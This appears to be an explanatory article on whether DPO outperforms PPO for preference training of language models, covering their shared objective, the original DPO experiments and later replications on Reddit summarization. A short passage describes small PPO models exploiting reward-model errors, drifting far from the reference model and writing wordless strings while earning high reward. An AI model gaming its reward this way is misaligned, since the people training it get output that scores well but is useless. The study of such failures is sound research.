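# Does DPO outperform PPO? How stronger PPO implementations changed the answer

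## What are PPO and DPO, and why might they be expected to give the same result?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are two methods for training a language model on human preferences. Both use pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person, or another model in a person's place, has marked the better one. To use PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, developers first train a separate model on these pairs to score responses. The language model then writes new responses, and PPO adjusts it towards the ones that score well. DPO trains the language model directly on the marked pairs, without a scoring model or new responses, and its loss is much like the one used to train a spam filter.

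John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published PPO in 2017 as a general algorithm, and it became the usual choice for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind ChatGPT. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective that PPO maximizes and reported that this much simpler method matched or beat PPO. Within about a year, other groups found that PPO did better. Xu, Fu and colleagues changed PPO's settings in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) and found that it outperformed DPO on dialogue and code. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO by a smaller margin across five preference datasets.

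The conflict is puzzling because PPO and DPO solve the same problem in theory. The mathematics that explains why also shows where a difference in their results could come from.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Before either method comes in, developers take a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on example responses. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces the SFT model, from which both PPO and DPO start. In the textbook pipeline, labellers then compare two responses that the SFT model wrote to the same prompt. Each comparison yields a preference pair: a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. (In practice researchers often reuse a public dataset whose responses came from some other model.)

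To learn anything general from such pairs, one needs an assumption about how they arise. PPO-based RLHF and DPO usually make the same one, the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the chance of people preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference in reward:

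P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

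The assumption is questionable. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call it unreasonable for data that combine many raters' judgments, as large datasets must. But both methods rely on it, so its failure alone gives no reason to expect one to outperform the other.

### The shared objective

Write π for the language model in training (the "policy", in reinforcement learning terms) and π_ref for the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. Both methods aim at the policy that maximizes

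average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the average over prompts and over responses that π itself writes. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the log-ratio

h(x, y) = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

over responses from π. A response with a log-ratio of +2 is about 7.4 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model. At −3 it is about a twentieth as likely.

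The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the policy could produce odd responses for which the learned reward is badly wrong, or settle on a single high-scoring answer. If β is too large, the policy barely changes. Ivison and colleagues found that tuning β mattered for PPO's performance, so any comparison depends partly on how β was chosen.

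### One PPO update

Developers need a reward before they can run PPO. To build a reward model, they take a copy of the SFT model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it on the preference pairs with the loss −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Minimizing this loss fits the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood. If responses can be checked directly, for example by running test cases on a program, the outcome can serve as the reward instead.

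The training program then repeats the following loop.

1. It draws a batch of prompts and has the current policy write a response to each.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. Say one of them gets 1.2.
3. The program subtracts the KL penalty. If the response has a log-ratio of +2 and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 and the net reward is 1.0.
4. A further network, the value model, predicts from the text so far how much net reward is still to come. The advantage is how much better things turned out than it predicted. If the value model had predicted 0.7 before the first token, that token gets an advantage of +0.3.
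5. The program raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of tokens with negative ones, within limits. It also trains the value model towards the rewards that actually came in.

The limits in the last step are PPO's signature. For each token, let q be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

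min(q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" cuts q off at the two bounds and ε is a small number, commonly 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability improves the objective up to 0.12 and not beyond. If its advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops paying at 0.08. The batch is only trustworthy evidence about policies close to the one that produced it, and clipping removes the incentive to go further before the next batch arrives.

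Step 4 also involves choosing how to estimate the advantage. Most implementations use generalized advantage estimation, which has two settings, γ and λ. The discount γ shrinks rewards that arrive later in the response. The setting λ controls how much the estimate relies on the value model's intermediate predictions rather than the reward that actually followed. A lower λ relies more on the predictions, which makes the estimates less noisy but increases the risk of bias. With both set to 1, the advantage is the net reward from that token onward minus the prediction, as in the example.

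An implementer has to settle something at every stage. The right-hand column below shows what Xu and colleagues chose.

| Stage | What the implementer chooses | Example setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Prompts, sampling temperature, cut-off for unlikely tokens, maximum length | Temperature 1.0; the 200 likeliest tokens; 256 tokens for dialogue, 1,024 for code |
| Scoring | Source of the reward, limits on extreme scores | Reward model for dialogue, test cases for code; scores clipped at 20 |
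| KL penalty | β, fixed or moving reference model | β = 0.1; a reference model that slowly follows the policy |
| Advantages | γ, λ, whether to normalize | γ = λ = 1; advantages and values both normalized |
| Update | Batch size, number of mini-batches, learning rates, ε | 512 responses in 4 mini-batches; learning rate 0.00001 for the policy, half that for the value model |
| Stopping | Number of passes, which checkpoint to keep | 5 epochs for dialogue, 16 for code; the checkpoint with the best validation result |

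Two of these, advantage normalization and batch size, govern how noisy each step is, and they turn out to matter a great deal.

Other choices would never appear in such a table. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists more than twenty from an attempt to reproduce an early OpenAI summarization system. One is to switch off dropout, the common practice of randomly disabling parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives a token slightly different probabilities on each pass, so q is not 1 even before the first update and the clipping acts on noise. Another concerns the token that marks the end of a text, which many programmers also use as padding to fill short sequences up to a common length. The SFT loss ignores padding, so the model never learns to end its summaries. Neither mistake would crash the program,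 so a researcher could make both, get a mediocre PPO model, and blame the algorithm.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO begins with the observation that the shared objective has an exact solution on paper. For any reward function r, the best policy is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The policy π_r multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then divides by Z(x) so that they sum to one. Rearranging the objective for a prompt gives −β · KL(π ‖ π_r) + β · log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π_r.

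Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model for a preferred and a rejected response. Both answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β · log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a preference probability in terms of two log-ratios, which any language model can compute:

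P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(β · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)])

The last step is to fit the policy by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model. For one pair the loss is

−log σ(β · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)])

This is the reward model's loss with β · h(x, y) in place of r(x, y). The DPO paper's title therefore calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

Suppose, for example, that β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the implied probability that people prefer y⁺ is σ(0.5), about 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, about 0.47. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, both log-ratios are zero, the implied probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The policy's odds of producing the preferred response rather than the rejected one are e⁵, or about 148, times the reference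 model's, but with β at 0.1 this large shift raises the implied probability only from 0.5 to 0.62.

The loss depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −10 and −15 would give the same loss as those in the example. Both responses would then be far less likely than under the reference model, and the probability they lost would have gone to responses outside the pair.

Each training pair pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The pair's weight equals the probability the model currently gives to the wrong order (0.38 in the example), so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

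DPO doesn't train a reward model or a value model, and it avoids the slow step of generating text during training. It keeps two models in memory, while PPO typically keeps three or four. DPO also has far fewer settings to choose. The original DPO paper used defaults of β = 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 0.000001, with β = 0.5 for summarization. The reference model needs some care. When the SFT model that wrote the pairs is not available, the paper first fine-tunes a model on the preferred responses and uses that as the reference.

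### When the two methods share an optimum

On this account, DPO does the same job as PPO without the separate reward model and reinforcement learning step, and early papers described the two as equivalent in theory. There is even an argument that PPO should do worse. Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on preference pairs cannot contain more information about preferences than the pairs do, and may contain less. Sampling new responses from the policy doesn't add any, because humans don't judge those responses.

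Two papers prove that PPO and DPO give the same result under certain conditions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods reach the best possible value of their shared objective if the reward model can represent the true reward, the policy can represent the best policy, and both methods optimize exactly on unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues replace the unlimited data condition with a requirement that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions.

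- The same preference data go into PPO's reward model and into DPO, with the same β and the same fixed reference model.
- The policy can represent the solution. The closed-form optimum assumes a policy free to assign any probabilities at all, and a real network has a limited number of parameters.
- The data cover enough of the possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, require more for DPO: no policy may make any response more than some fixed multiple likelier than the reference model does. For PPO-style methods, which keep measuring the KL penalty on fresh samples, they need this only of policies close to the reference model.
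- Both optimizations run all the way to the optimum.

The coverage condition is compatible with the equivalence result of Swamy and colleagues, even though they state that result regardless of coverage. Their theorem concerns the set of optima, which can contain many models when the data don't determine the reward of some responses. Two training runs can therefore each find an optimum and still produce different models.

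No real experiment meets all of these conditions. Researchers have tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, networks of fixed size, and a budget for only a few training passes. A measured gap between PPO and DPO must therefore come from an unmet condition, incomplete optimization, or the way the researchers judged the results, so it does not refute the mathematics.

According to Shi and colleagues, which method does better depends on which condition fails. When the reward model is good enough but the policy cannot represent the best solution, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. When the reward model is too weak but the policy is strong enough, DPO has the advantage. When both fall short, either can do better. Limited data can also lead to different results. In a task they constructed, only k of d features affect the reward. With n preference pairs, DPO's error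 shrinks in proportion to d/n, while the error of a reward model that exploits the sparsity falls to roughly k · log d / n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the difference is about fourteenfold, ignoring constants. The task is artificial, with two-token responses and a linear model, so it shows that such a gap can exist but not how large it is in practice.

A more mundane possibility is that PPO and DPO give different results because of optimization. PPO has many more settings to get wrong, and a badly tuned run is weak evidence of what PPO can achieve. Some tuning choices also change the objective. For example, if the reference model is updated during training, the equivalence theorems no longer apply as stated.

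### Win rate and pass@k

Most evaluations do not test the objective that PPO and DPO share, so they can create or hide a gap between the two methods. The direct test is to plot average reward against KL distance from the reference model and compare the methods at the same distance. This requires a ground-truth reward, which rarely exists for open-ended text.

Researchers mostly report a win rate instead, which is the share of comparisons in which a human or model judge prefers one method's response. The meaning of a win rate depends on what the method is compared with. Rafailov and colleagues compared each method with a fixed baseline, such as human-written summaries, mainly using GPT-4 as the judge. Other comparisons set PPO's responses directly against DPO's. Judges can also be biased toward longer answers or whichever answer comes first. To reduce the effect of order, Xu and colleagues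 showed GPT-4 each pair twice with the positions swapped, and counted a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. They used 100 queries, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

The usual measure for code is pass@k, the share of programming problems that at least one of k generated programs solves. If a model writes five programs for each of 200 problems, and for 30 problems at least one program passes all the tests, its pass@5 is 15%. The figure can only rise with k, so pass@5 and pass@100 are not comparable. In a related measure, written k@n, the model writes n programs, the public tests in the problem description screen them, and only k go on to the hidden tests. In 10@1k, the model gets 1,000 attempts and 10 submissions.

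## What did the original DPO experiments show, and how strong was the PPO they used?

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarizing Reddit posts, and answering users' queries. DPO outperformed PPO on the first two. On the third, they had no PPO model good enough for a useful comparison.

The quality of the PPO baseline in "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" varied a lot by task. The paper tuned PPO for the film reviews but published almost nothing about how it was trained for the summaries. For the queries, it used a PPO model that someone else had put online.

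### Film reviews with a known reward

The film-review task is the only one of the three that tests the shared objective directly. The model gets the first 2 to 8 tokens of an IMDb review and must continue it. An existing sentiment classifier rates how positive the result is, and its score is the ground-truth reward, so the task uses no human preferences.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large, an older 774-million-parameter model, on IMDb reviews. They used this SFT model to generate four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings. For each opening, they formed all six possible pairs of continuations and labeled the one with the higher classifier score in each pair as preferred, which gave 150,000 preference pairs. They trained the DPO model directly on these pairs. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best validation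 accuracy.

They ran PPO in three versions:

- PPO with the learned reward model, as in ordinary RLHF.
- PPO with the classifier's actual scores, on the default settings of TRL, a popular open-source library.
- PPO with the classifier's actual scores and an improved implementation. Here the researchers normalized the rewards, used batches of 1,024 samples and tuned the settings further. The version with the learned reward model got the same improvements.

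A method can often gain reward by drifting further from the reference model, so the researchers compared DPO and PPO at several settings each. They trained DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO with a target KL of 3, 6, 9 and 12. With two simpler baselines, there were 22 runs. Every 100 steps, they used test prompts to measure each model's average reward and its KL distance from the reference model. They plotted these points to get a frontier for each method, which shows the most reward it obtained at each distance.

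DPO had the best tradeoff between reward and KL by a wide margin. It got more reward than ordinary PPO at the same KL, and it also beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's true scores.

That last result is odd because PPO received the scores themselves, while DPO learned only which of two continuations scored higher. A poor reward model can't explain it, since these versions of PPO didn't use one.

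If DPO's model earns more reward than PPO's at the same KL distance, the main reason is probably that PPO did not fully maximize the objective the two methods share. For a given β, the exact solution to that objective has the highest reward any policy can reach at its KL distance, because a policy with more reward at the same distance would score higher on the objective. PPO with the true scores was trained to maximize this objective, using the same network as DPO. Differences between training and test prompts could explain a small gap, but hardly a wide one.

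PPO optimized badly in these runs, even after the researchers had put some work into it. They say they tuned its settings but don't list the values they tried. It is unclear whether a different learning rate, a better value model or more samples would have fixed the problem.

Rafailov and colleagues suggested that the cause was noise in PPO's updates. These can be very noisy unless PPO subtracts a baseline suited to the prompt from each reward, and a value model may learn that baseline poorly. DPO needs no baseline, because the corresponding term, β · log Z(x), drops out of its loss. This explanation is plausible, but no run in the film-review experiment isolates the effect of the baseline.

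The task also suited DPO unusually well. The SFT model generated all the pairs, so they covered the same kind of text that the model produced at the start of DPO training. A single classifier labelled the pairs consistently, whereas human labellers often disagree.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

For summarization, the researchers used TL;DR, a standard dataset of Reddit posts. OpenAI researchers had earlier collected human preferences between pairs of summaries of such posts. DPO and PPO both started from CarperAI's *openai_summarize_tldr_sft* (2023), a version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J that the open-source group had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. A different but similar model had written the summaries in the preference data, so this time DPO didn't have the advantage of training on pairs from its own reference model.

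For each post, GPT-4 compared a model's summary with the human-written one, in random order, and picked the better one. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, a gap small enough for sampling error to matter.

Both figures are for sampling at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from its unadjusted probabilities. As the temperature rose, PPO's win rate fell much faster than DPO's, and at high temperatures PPO's could drop to the level of plain GPT-J, which had not been fine-tuned for summaries.

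Rafailov and colleagues count DPO's robustness to sampling temperature as a practical strength. PPO's weaker results at high temperature may also indicate a problem with this particular PPO model. The objective that DPO and PPO share averages the reward over responses the policy samples from its own probabilities, which means at temperature 1, so training should improve responses at that temperature. A PPO model that writes decent summaries at temperature 0 and bad ones at temperature 1 may have had too little training, or may have trained on samples drawn in some other way. A very strong KL penalty could also be the cause, by holding the model close to an SFT model whose own samples were poor. The cause can't be identified without the training settings.

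The researchers then tested both models on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, though neither had been trained on such articles in this fine-tuning. They kept the instructions to GPT-4 the same, except for changing "forum post" to "news article". The win rates are against the dataset's own summaries.

| Sampling temperature | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

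DPO's lead is larger on news articles than on Reddit, although both models lose to the dataset's summaries most of the time. The researchers concluded only that DPO models may generalize about as well as PPO models. This was worth checking because PPO had also trained on extra Reddit posts without preference labels, and DPO hadn't. But the result adds less evidence about the two algorithms than it seems to, because the test reused the same two models. If the PPO model was weak on Reddit, that weakness carried over to the news articles.

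### Where the summarization PPO came from

Rafailov and colleagues name trlX, CarperAI's training library, and the SFT model from which PPO started. They give no batch size, KL coefficient or training length for PPO on this task, and they don't say whether they trained the PPO model themselves or used an existing one. One existing PPO model for the same task, CarperAI's *openai_summarize_tldr_ppo*, is a GPT-J model that can be downloaded but has no documentation.

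So the origin of the PPO model behind the 57% is uncertain. The best available guess at how it was made is CarperAI's public recipe for GPT-J, which Weights & Biases describes in the tutorial *Implementing RLHF* and in an earlier, shorter version, *Learning to Summarize using trlx*.

The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 116,722 posts. The reward model starts from the SFT model and is trained on about 93,000 human comparisons. During PPO, the reward for each new summary is its reward model score minus the score of the human-written summary of the same post, along with the usual KL penalty. The subtracted score is the same for every summary of a given post, so it reduces noise without changing the optimum.

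Two choices in the earlier write-up look weaker. CarperAI took the prompts for PPO from the validation set of 6,447 posts and picked the final model by its average reward on that same set. A model that exploits errors in the reward model will also get a high average reward, so this selection method can't catch the problem and may even select for it. The recipe also trained only 8 of GPT-J's 28 layers and froze the rest.

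The tutorial's only results are a rising reward, some sample summaries, and ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with the human-written one. The PPO model scored lower on ROUGE than the SFT model. This isn't a sign of failure, because OpenAI's models had shown the same drop and ROUGE is a poor guide to what people prefer. But the tutorial didn't test whether people, or GPT-4, preferred the PPO summaries.

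CarperAI's developers did report such a test for other models. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train models on the same summarization task, starting mainly from the Pythia family of open models. Human raters preferred their 6-billion-parameter PPO model to its own SFT model in more than 70% of comparisons. So trlX could produce good PPO models for this task, at least when its developers used it.

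They also found that PPO was sensitive to its settings. They used batches of at least 128 samples because larger batches made results vary less from run to run. They divided rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, normalized the advantages in each batch, and used a learning rate well below the one for supervised fine-tuning. In their dialogue runs, PPO overfitted heavily to the reward model if it ran too long or had too weak a KL penalty, so they stopped training early. For summarization, they too trained only eight layers, so freezing the rest evidently didn't ruin their results. In a simpler sentiment task, however, they could freeze only about half of a model's layers before the best attainable reward began to fall.

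Havrilla and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005 in their summarization runs, while DPO used β = 0.5 on the same task, a hundred times larger. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Havrilla and colleagues rescaled the rewards first. But rescaling would cancel the difference only if the reward model's raw scores had a standard deviation of about 100, and such scores usually vary by a few points. If the PPO in the DPO paper used a similar KL coefficient, it was penalized much less than DPO for moving away from the SFT model, and we can't tell from the win rate how much of the difference came from the algorithm and how much from the weaker penalty.

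### What human raters preferred

Rafailov and colleagues also ran a study with human judges, mainly to check whether GPT-4 was a fair substitute for them. The study is also the paper's only direct comparison of DPO and PPO judged by people.

The raters were volunteers, mostly Stanford students and recent graduates with a background in computer science. The analysis covers 24 of them, who made 25 comparisons each, and excludes ties, which were about 1% of the judgments. In every comparison, one summary came from PPO at temperature 0, where it did best. The other came from DPO, from the SFT model, or from PPO at temperature 1.

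GPT-4 judged summaries using two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the post's important information. The concise prompt also asked GPT-4 to favor brevity. The table shows how often each method beat PPO at temperature 0.

| Method and temperature | Human judgments | Human raters | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
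| SFT model, 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO, 1.0 | 199 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

The raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of judgments (about 158 of 272). Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 65% of the time, so many of these choices must have been close.

Whether GPT-4 rates DPO above PPO depends on the wording of its prompt. PPO is slightly ahead under the simple prompt, and DPO is ahead under the concise one. The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results, including the 61% and 57% on Reddit posts. This was a reasonable choice, because GPT-4 with the simple prompt favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and the concise prompt brought its win rates for DPO and the SFT model closer to the human ones. Still, DPO's lead under GPT-4 is fragile because it depends on the prompt, and the human ratings are better evidence for it.

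Human raters preferred the SFT model to PPO in 43% of judgments, so PPO at its best temperature beat the model it had started from in only 57%. Havrilla and colleagues got more than 70% in the equivalent comparison. The difference is weak evidence, because the two studies had different base models and raters, and 122 judgments aren't many. With GPT-4 as the judge and the concise prompt, PPO's win rate over the SFT model was 68%, which is much closer. Still, the human result suggests that this PPO baseline gained less from training than PPO can on this task.

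### Dialogue without a working PPO model

The third task used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has about 170,000 dialogues between a person and an AI assistant. Each ends with two replies and a label for the one that a human preferred. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred replies, then trained the resulting model with DPO, also using it as the reference model. They tested on dialogues with a single exchange, and GPT-4 compared each model's reply with the preferred reply in the dataset.

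For PPO, the DPO researchers tested *ppo_hh_pythia-6B*, a model that a developer with the username reciprocate had uploaded to Hugging Face in January 2023. The DPO paper links it to the dialogue examples in trlX. The researchers tried various prompts and sampling temperatures but could not get it to outperform the base version of Pythia-2.8B, a model less than half its size with no preference training.

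This result isn't evidence about PPO in general. Havrilla and colleagues trained PPO on the helpfulness part of the same data, at sizes from 160 million to 20 billion parameters, and human raters preferred the PPO model to its SFT counterpart at least 60% of the time at every size. Either the downloaded model was poor or it needed a prompt format that the DPO researchers didn't find.

They used best-of-128 sampling in place of PPO. The fine-tuned model writes 128 replies to a query, a learned reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring reply is the answer. This is far too slow for everyday use, but it optimizes for the same reward as PPO without reinforcement learning, which can go wrong. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better. Among the methods that needed a practical amount of compute, only DPO improved on the dataset's preferred replies.

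Best-of-128 is a strong substitute for PPO because it scores close to the highest average reward possible at the same KL divergence from the starting model, assuming the rewards of the model's replies follow a normal distribution. Picking the best of N samples gives a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.9 for N = 128. The best of 128 replies scores on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the exact solution of the objective that DPO and PPO share would score √(2 × 3.9), or about 2.8, standard deviations above it at a KL of 3.9.

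PPO can optimize a reward model further than best-of-N sampling does. But the win rate of best-of-N levelled off somewhere between 64 and 128 samples, which suggests that optimizing the same reward model harder would have gained little. As a substitute for PPO, best-of-N can't show how PPO would perform with a better reward model. The dialogue experiment is good evidence that DPO can match strong optimization of one particular reward model, but it provides no evidence about PPO training itself.

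### "Virtually no tuning"

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO matches or outperforms PPO-based methods with "virtually no tuning of hyperparameters".

| Task | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Four values of β | Four KL targets; normalized rewards, batches of 1,024 and further tuning, plus a version on library defaults |
| Reddit summaries | β = 0.5, otherwise the default settings | The same SFT model as a start; settings unpublished |
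| Dialogue | Default settings | A downloaded model, tried with various prompts and temperatures |

The claim that DPO was barely tuned holds up fairly well. The only visible change from the default settings is a higher β for summarization. The researchers say that they didn't meaningfully tune β, and that DPO might therefore do even better with tuning.

This is persuasive as a claim about convenience. Someone with a set of preference pairs could get a good model from DPO with little tuning, while PPO was difficult even for experienced practitioners. That alone would explain much of DPO's popularity.

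The low effort put into DPO doesn't show whether it beats PPO at its best. Answering that requires a PPO run on real human preferences, with enough tuning and published detail for others to judge its quality. PPO was tuned enough in the film review experiment, but the preferences came from a classifier instead of people. The Reddit summarization experiment used human preferences, but almost nothing is known about its PPO model.

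## What happened when the summarization task was run again with a careful PPO?

From 2024 on, several groups trained open models on TL;DR summarization again, using PPO and DPO with published settings. PPO tied with DPO in one study and beat it by 9 to 26 percentage points in two others. But PPO was not clearly better than simpler methods that also learn from fresh samples scored by a reward model, so the results are stronger evidence for that kind of training than for PPO itself.

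### A PPO recipe that others could check

Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's original TL;DR pipeline and published the kind of detail that was missing for the 2023 PPO model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds at each size, and released the code, models and training logs. The PPO models learned from a million of their own summaries, which took about 8.6 passes through the training posts.

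They did very little tuning. They used the same learning rate, 0.000003, for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, and didn't search for a better one. They concentrated on implementation details, several of which concern how a summary is scored.

A reward model produces a score after every token, but its training loss applies only to the score at the marker that ends the text. The other scores are meaningless and, in practice, almost always negative, so a summary that never ends has no valid score. The program therefore always samples 53 tokens, the maximum length of the human-written summaries, and cuts the text at the first end marker. If there is no marker, the summary gets a fixed score of −1, so that PPO trains the model to finish within the limit.

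The researchers also shifted the reward model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves the best policy unchanged, but here the −1 for unfinished summaries stays fixed, so the shift can change which policy is best. If finished summaries typically scored −5, PPO could increase the reward by training the model never to finish a summary.

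Huang and colleagues also initialized the value model from the reward model, which had already learned to distinguish good summaries from bad ones. This should give PPO more useful advantages in its first updates, when the estimates of a value model without that training would be mostly arbitrary.

The paper doesn't measure how much each of these three details contributed. It does test reward whitening, which divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation. With whitening, the summaries were shorter, and GPT-3.5, the judge in this study, preferred them less often. Among summaries of equal length, whitening made little difference.

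The recipe worked well for the larger models. GPT-3.5 rated the best 6.9B model's summaries above the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. PPO's summaries were longer than the SFT model's, which could have inflated this figure, but PPO also beat the SFT model when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

In two of the four 1B runs, the models drifted to KL distances of about 50 and 85 and began to write strings of words without spaces. Their summaries won less than 20% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, yet these runs earned more reward than the others even after the KL penalty. PPO had successfully optimized the reward, and the failure came from the reward model. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, compared with 73% at 2.8B and 77% at 6.9B.

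### DPO's hidden reward model

Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models, but used them to study the narrower question of whether the implicit reward in DPO's loss, β · h(x, y), ranks summaries as accurately as an ordinary reward model does.

The researchers trained DPO and a separate reward model on the same preference pairs in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than the reward model on the validation pairs at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. The researchers suspect that DPO's objective is harder to optimize. Adjusting one output layer can change a reward model's score a lot, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect. They also point out that DPO's loss covers every token and depends on β.

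The implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected summaries both tended to fall during training. This means the model was becoming less likely to produce either kind of summary, which DPO's loss allows.

The accuracy gap between DPO models and reward models may be small. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024), a DPO model based on Pythia-2.8B ranked 65.9% of TL;DR pairs correctly. Huang and colleagues' reward models of that size averaged 66.9%, though the two studies may not have used exactly the same test pairs. On news articles, the DPO model was about as accurate as the first study's own reward model.

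### PPO and DPO side by side

Huang and colleagues published no win rate for their DPO models. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), from Cohere, compared PPO and DPO using Pythia-6.9B and found a tie. PPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 67.6% of the time, and DPO's did so 66.6% of the time. Each figure is based on 1,000 test posts, so its standard error is about 1.5 points.

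Two papers that introduced new training methods, *REBEL* (2024) and *Beyond RLHF* (2025), found that PPO clearly outperformed DPO. Both used PPO and DPO as baselines, averaged results over three seeds, and had GPT-4 judge 600 summaries.

| Study | Base model | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J 6B | 61% | 57% | −4 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | 66.6% | 67.6% | +1 |
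| *REBEL* | Pythia-1.4B | 42.7% | 51.7% | +9 |
| *REBEL* | Pythia-2.8B | 53.7% | 67.4% | +14 |
| *Beyond RLHF* | Pythia-2.8B | 47.3% | 72.0% | +25 |
| *Beyond RLHF* | Pythia-6.9B | 55.6% | 82.0% | +26 |

The last column is the safest to compare with 2023, because the win rates themselves depend on the base model, which changed from GPT-J to Pythia, and on the judge, GPT-4, which OpenAI updated several times over these two years.

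Ahmadian and colleagues came closest to repeating the original test. Their model was about the same size as GPT-J, they sampled from it at temperature 0, and their instructions to GPT-4 asked for a concise summary. *Beyond RLHF* sampled from DPO at temperature 0.1 and from PPO at 0.7. The higher temperature probably didn't help PPO, which had been more sensitive to temperature than DPO in 2023.

Huang and colleagues' figure of nearly 80% isn't comparable to the 57% from 2023, because they used GPT-3.5 as the judge, their instructions to it didn't ask for brevity, and PPO won more often when its summaries were longer. *REBEL* nevertheless copies a PPO result of 77.6% from that study into its table for 6.9B models, next to a DPO result of 68.4% that GPT-4 had judged. The table above leaves out this pair.

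With those cautions, the win rates hint at what changed. At 6.9B, DPO scored between 55.6% and 68.4%, a range that includes its 61% from 2023. PPO scored 67.6% and 82.0%, both well above its 57% from 2023. We would expect this if the 2023 PPO model was weak and the later ones were better trained.

*REBEL* and *Beyond RLHF* trained DPO on the same base model and preference data, yet their DPO results differ by 13 points. So a gap between PPO and DPO in a single study can depend a lot on how well that study ran DPO.

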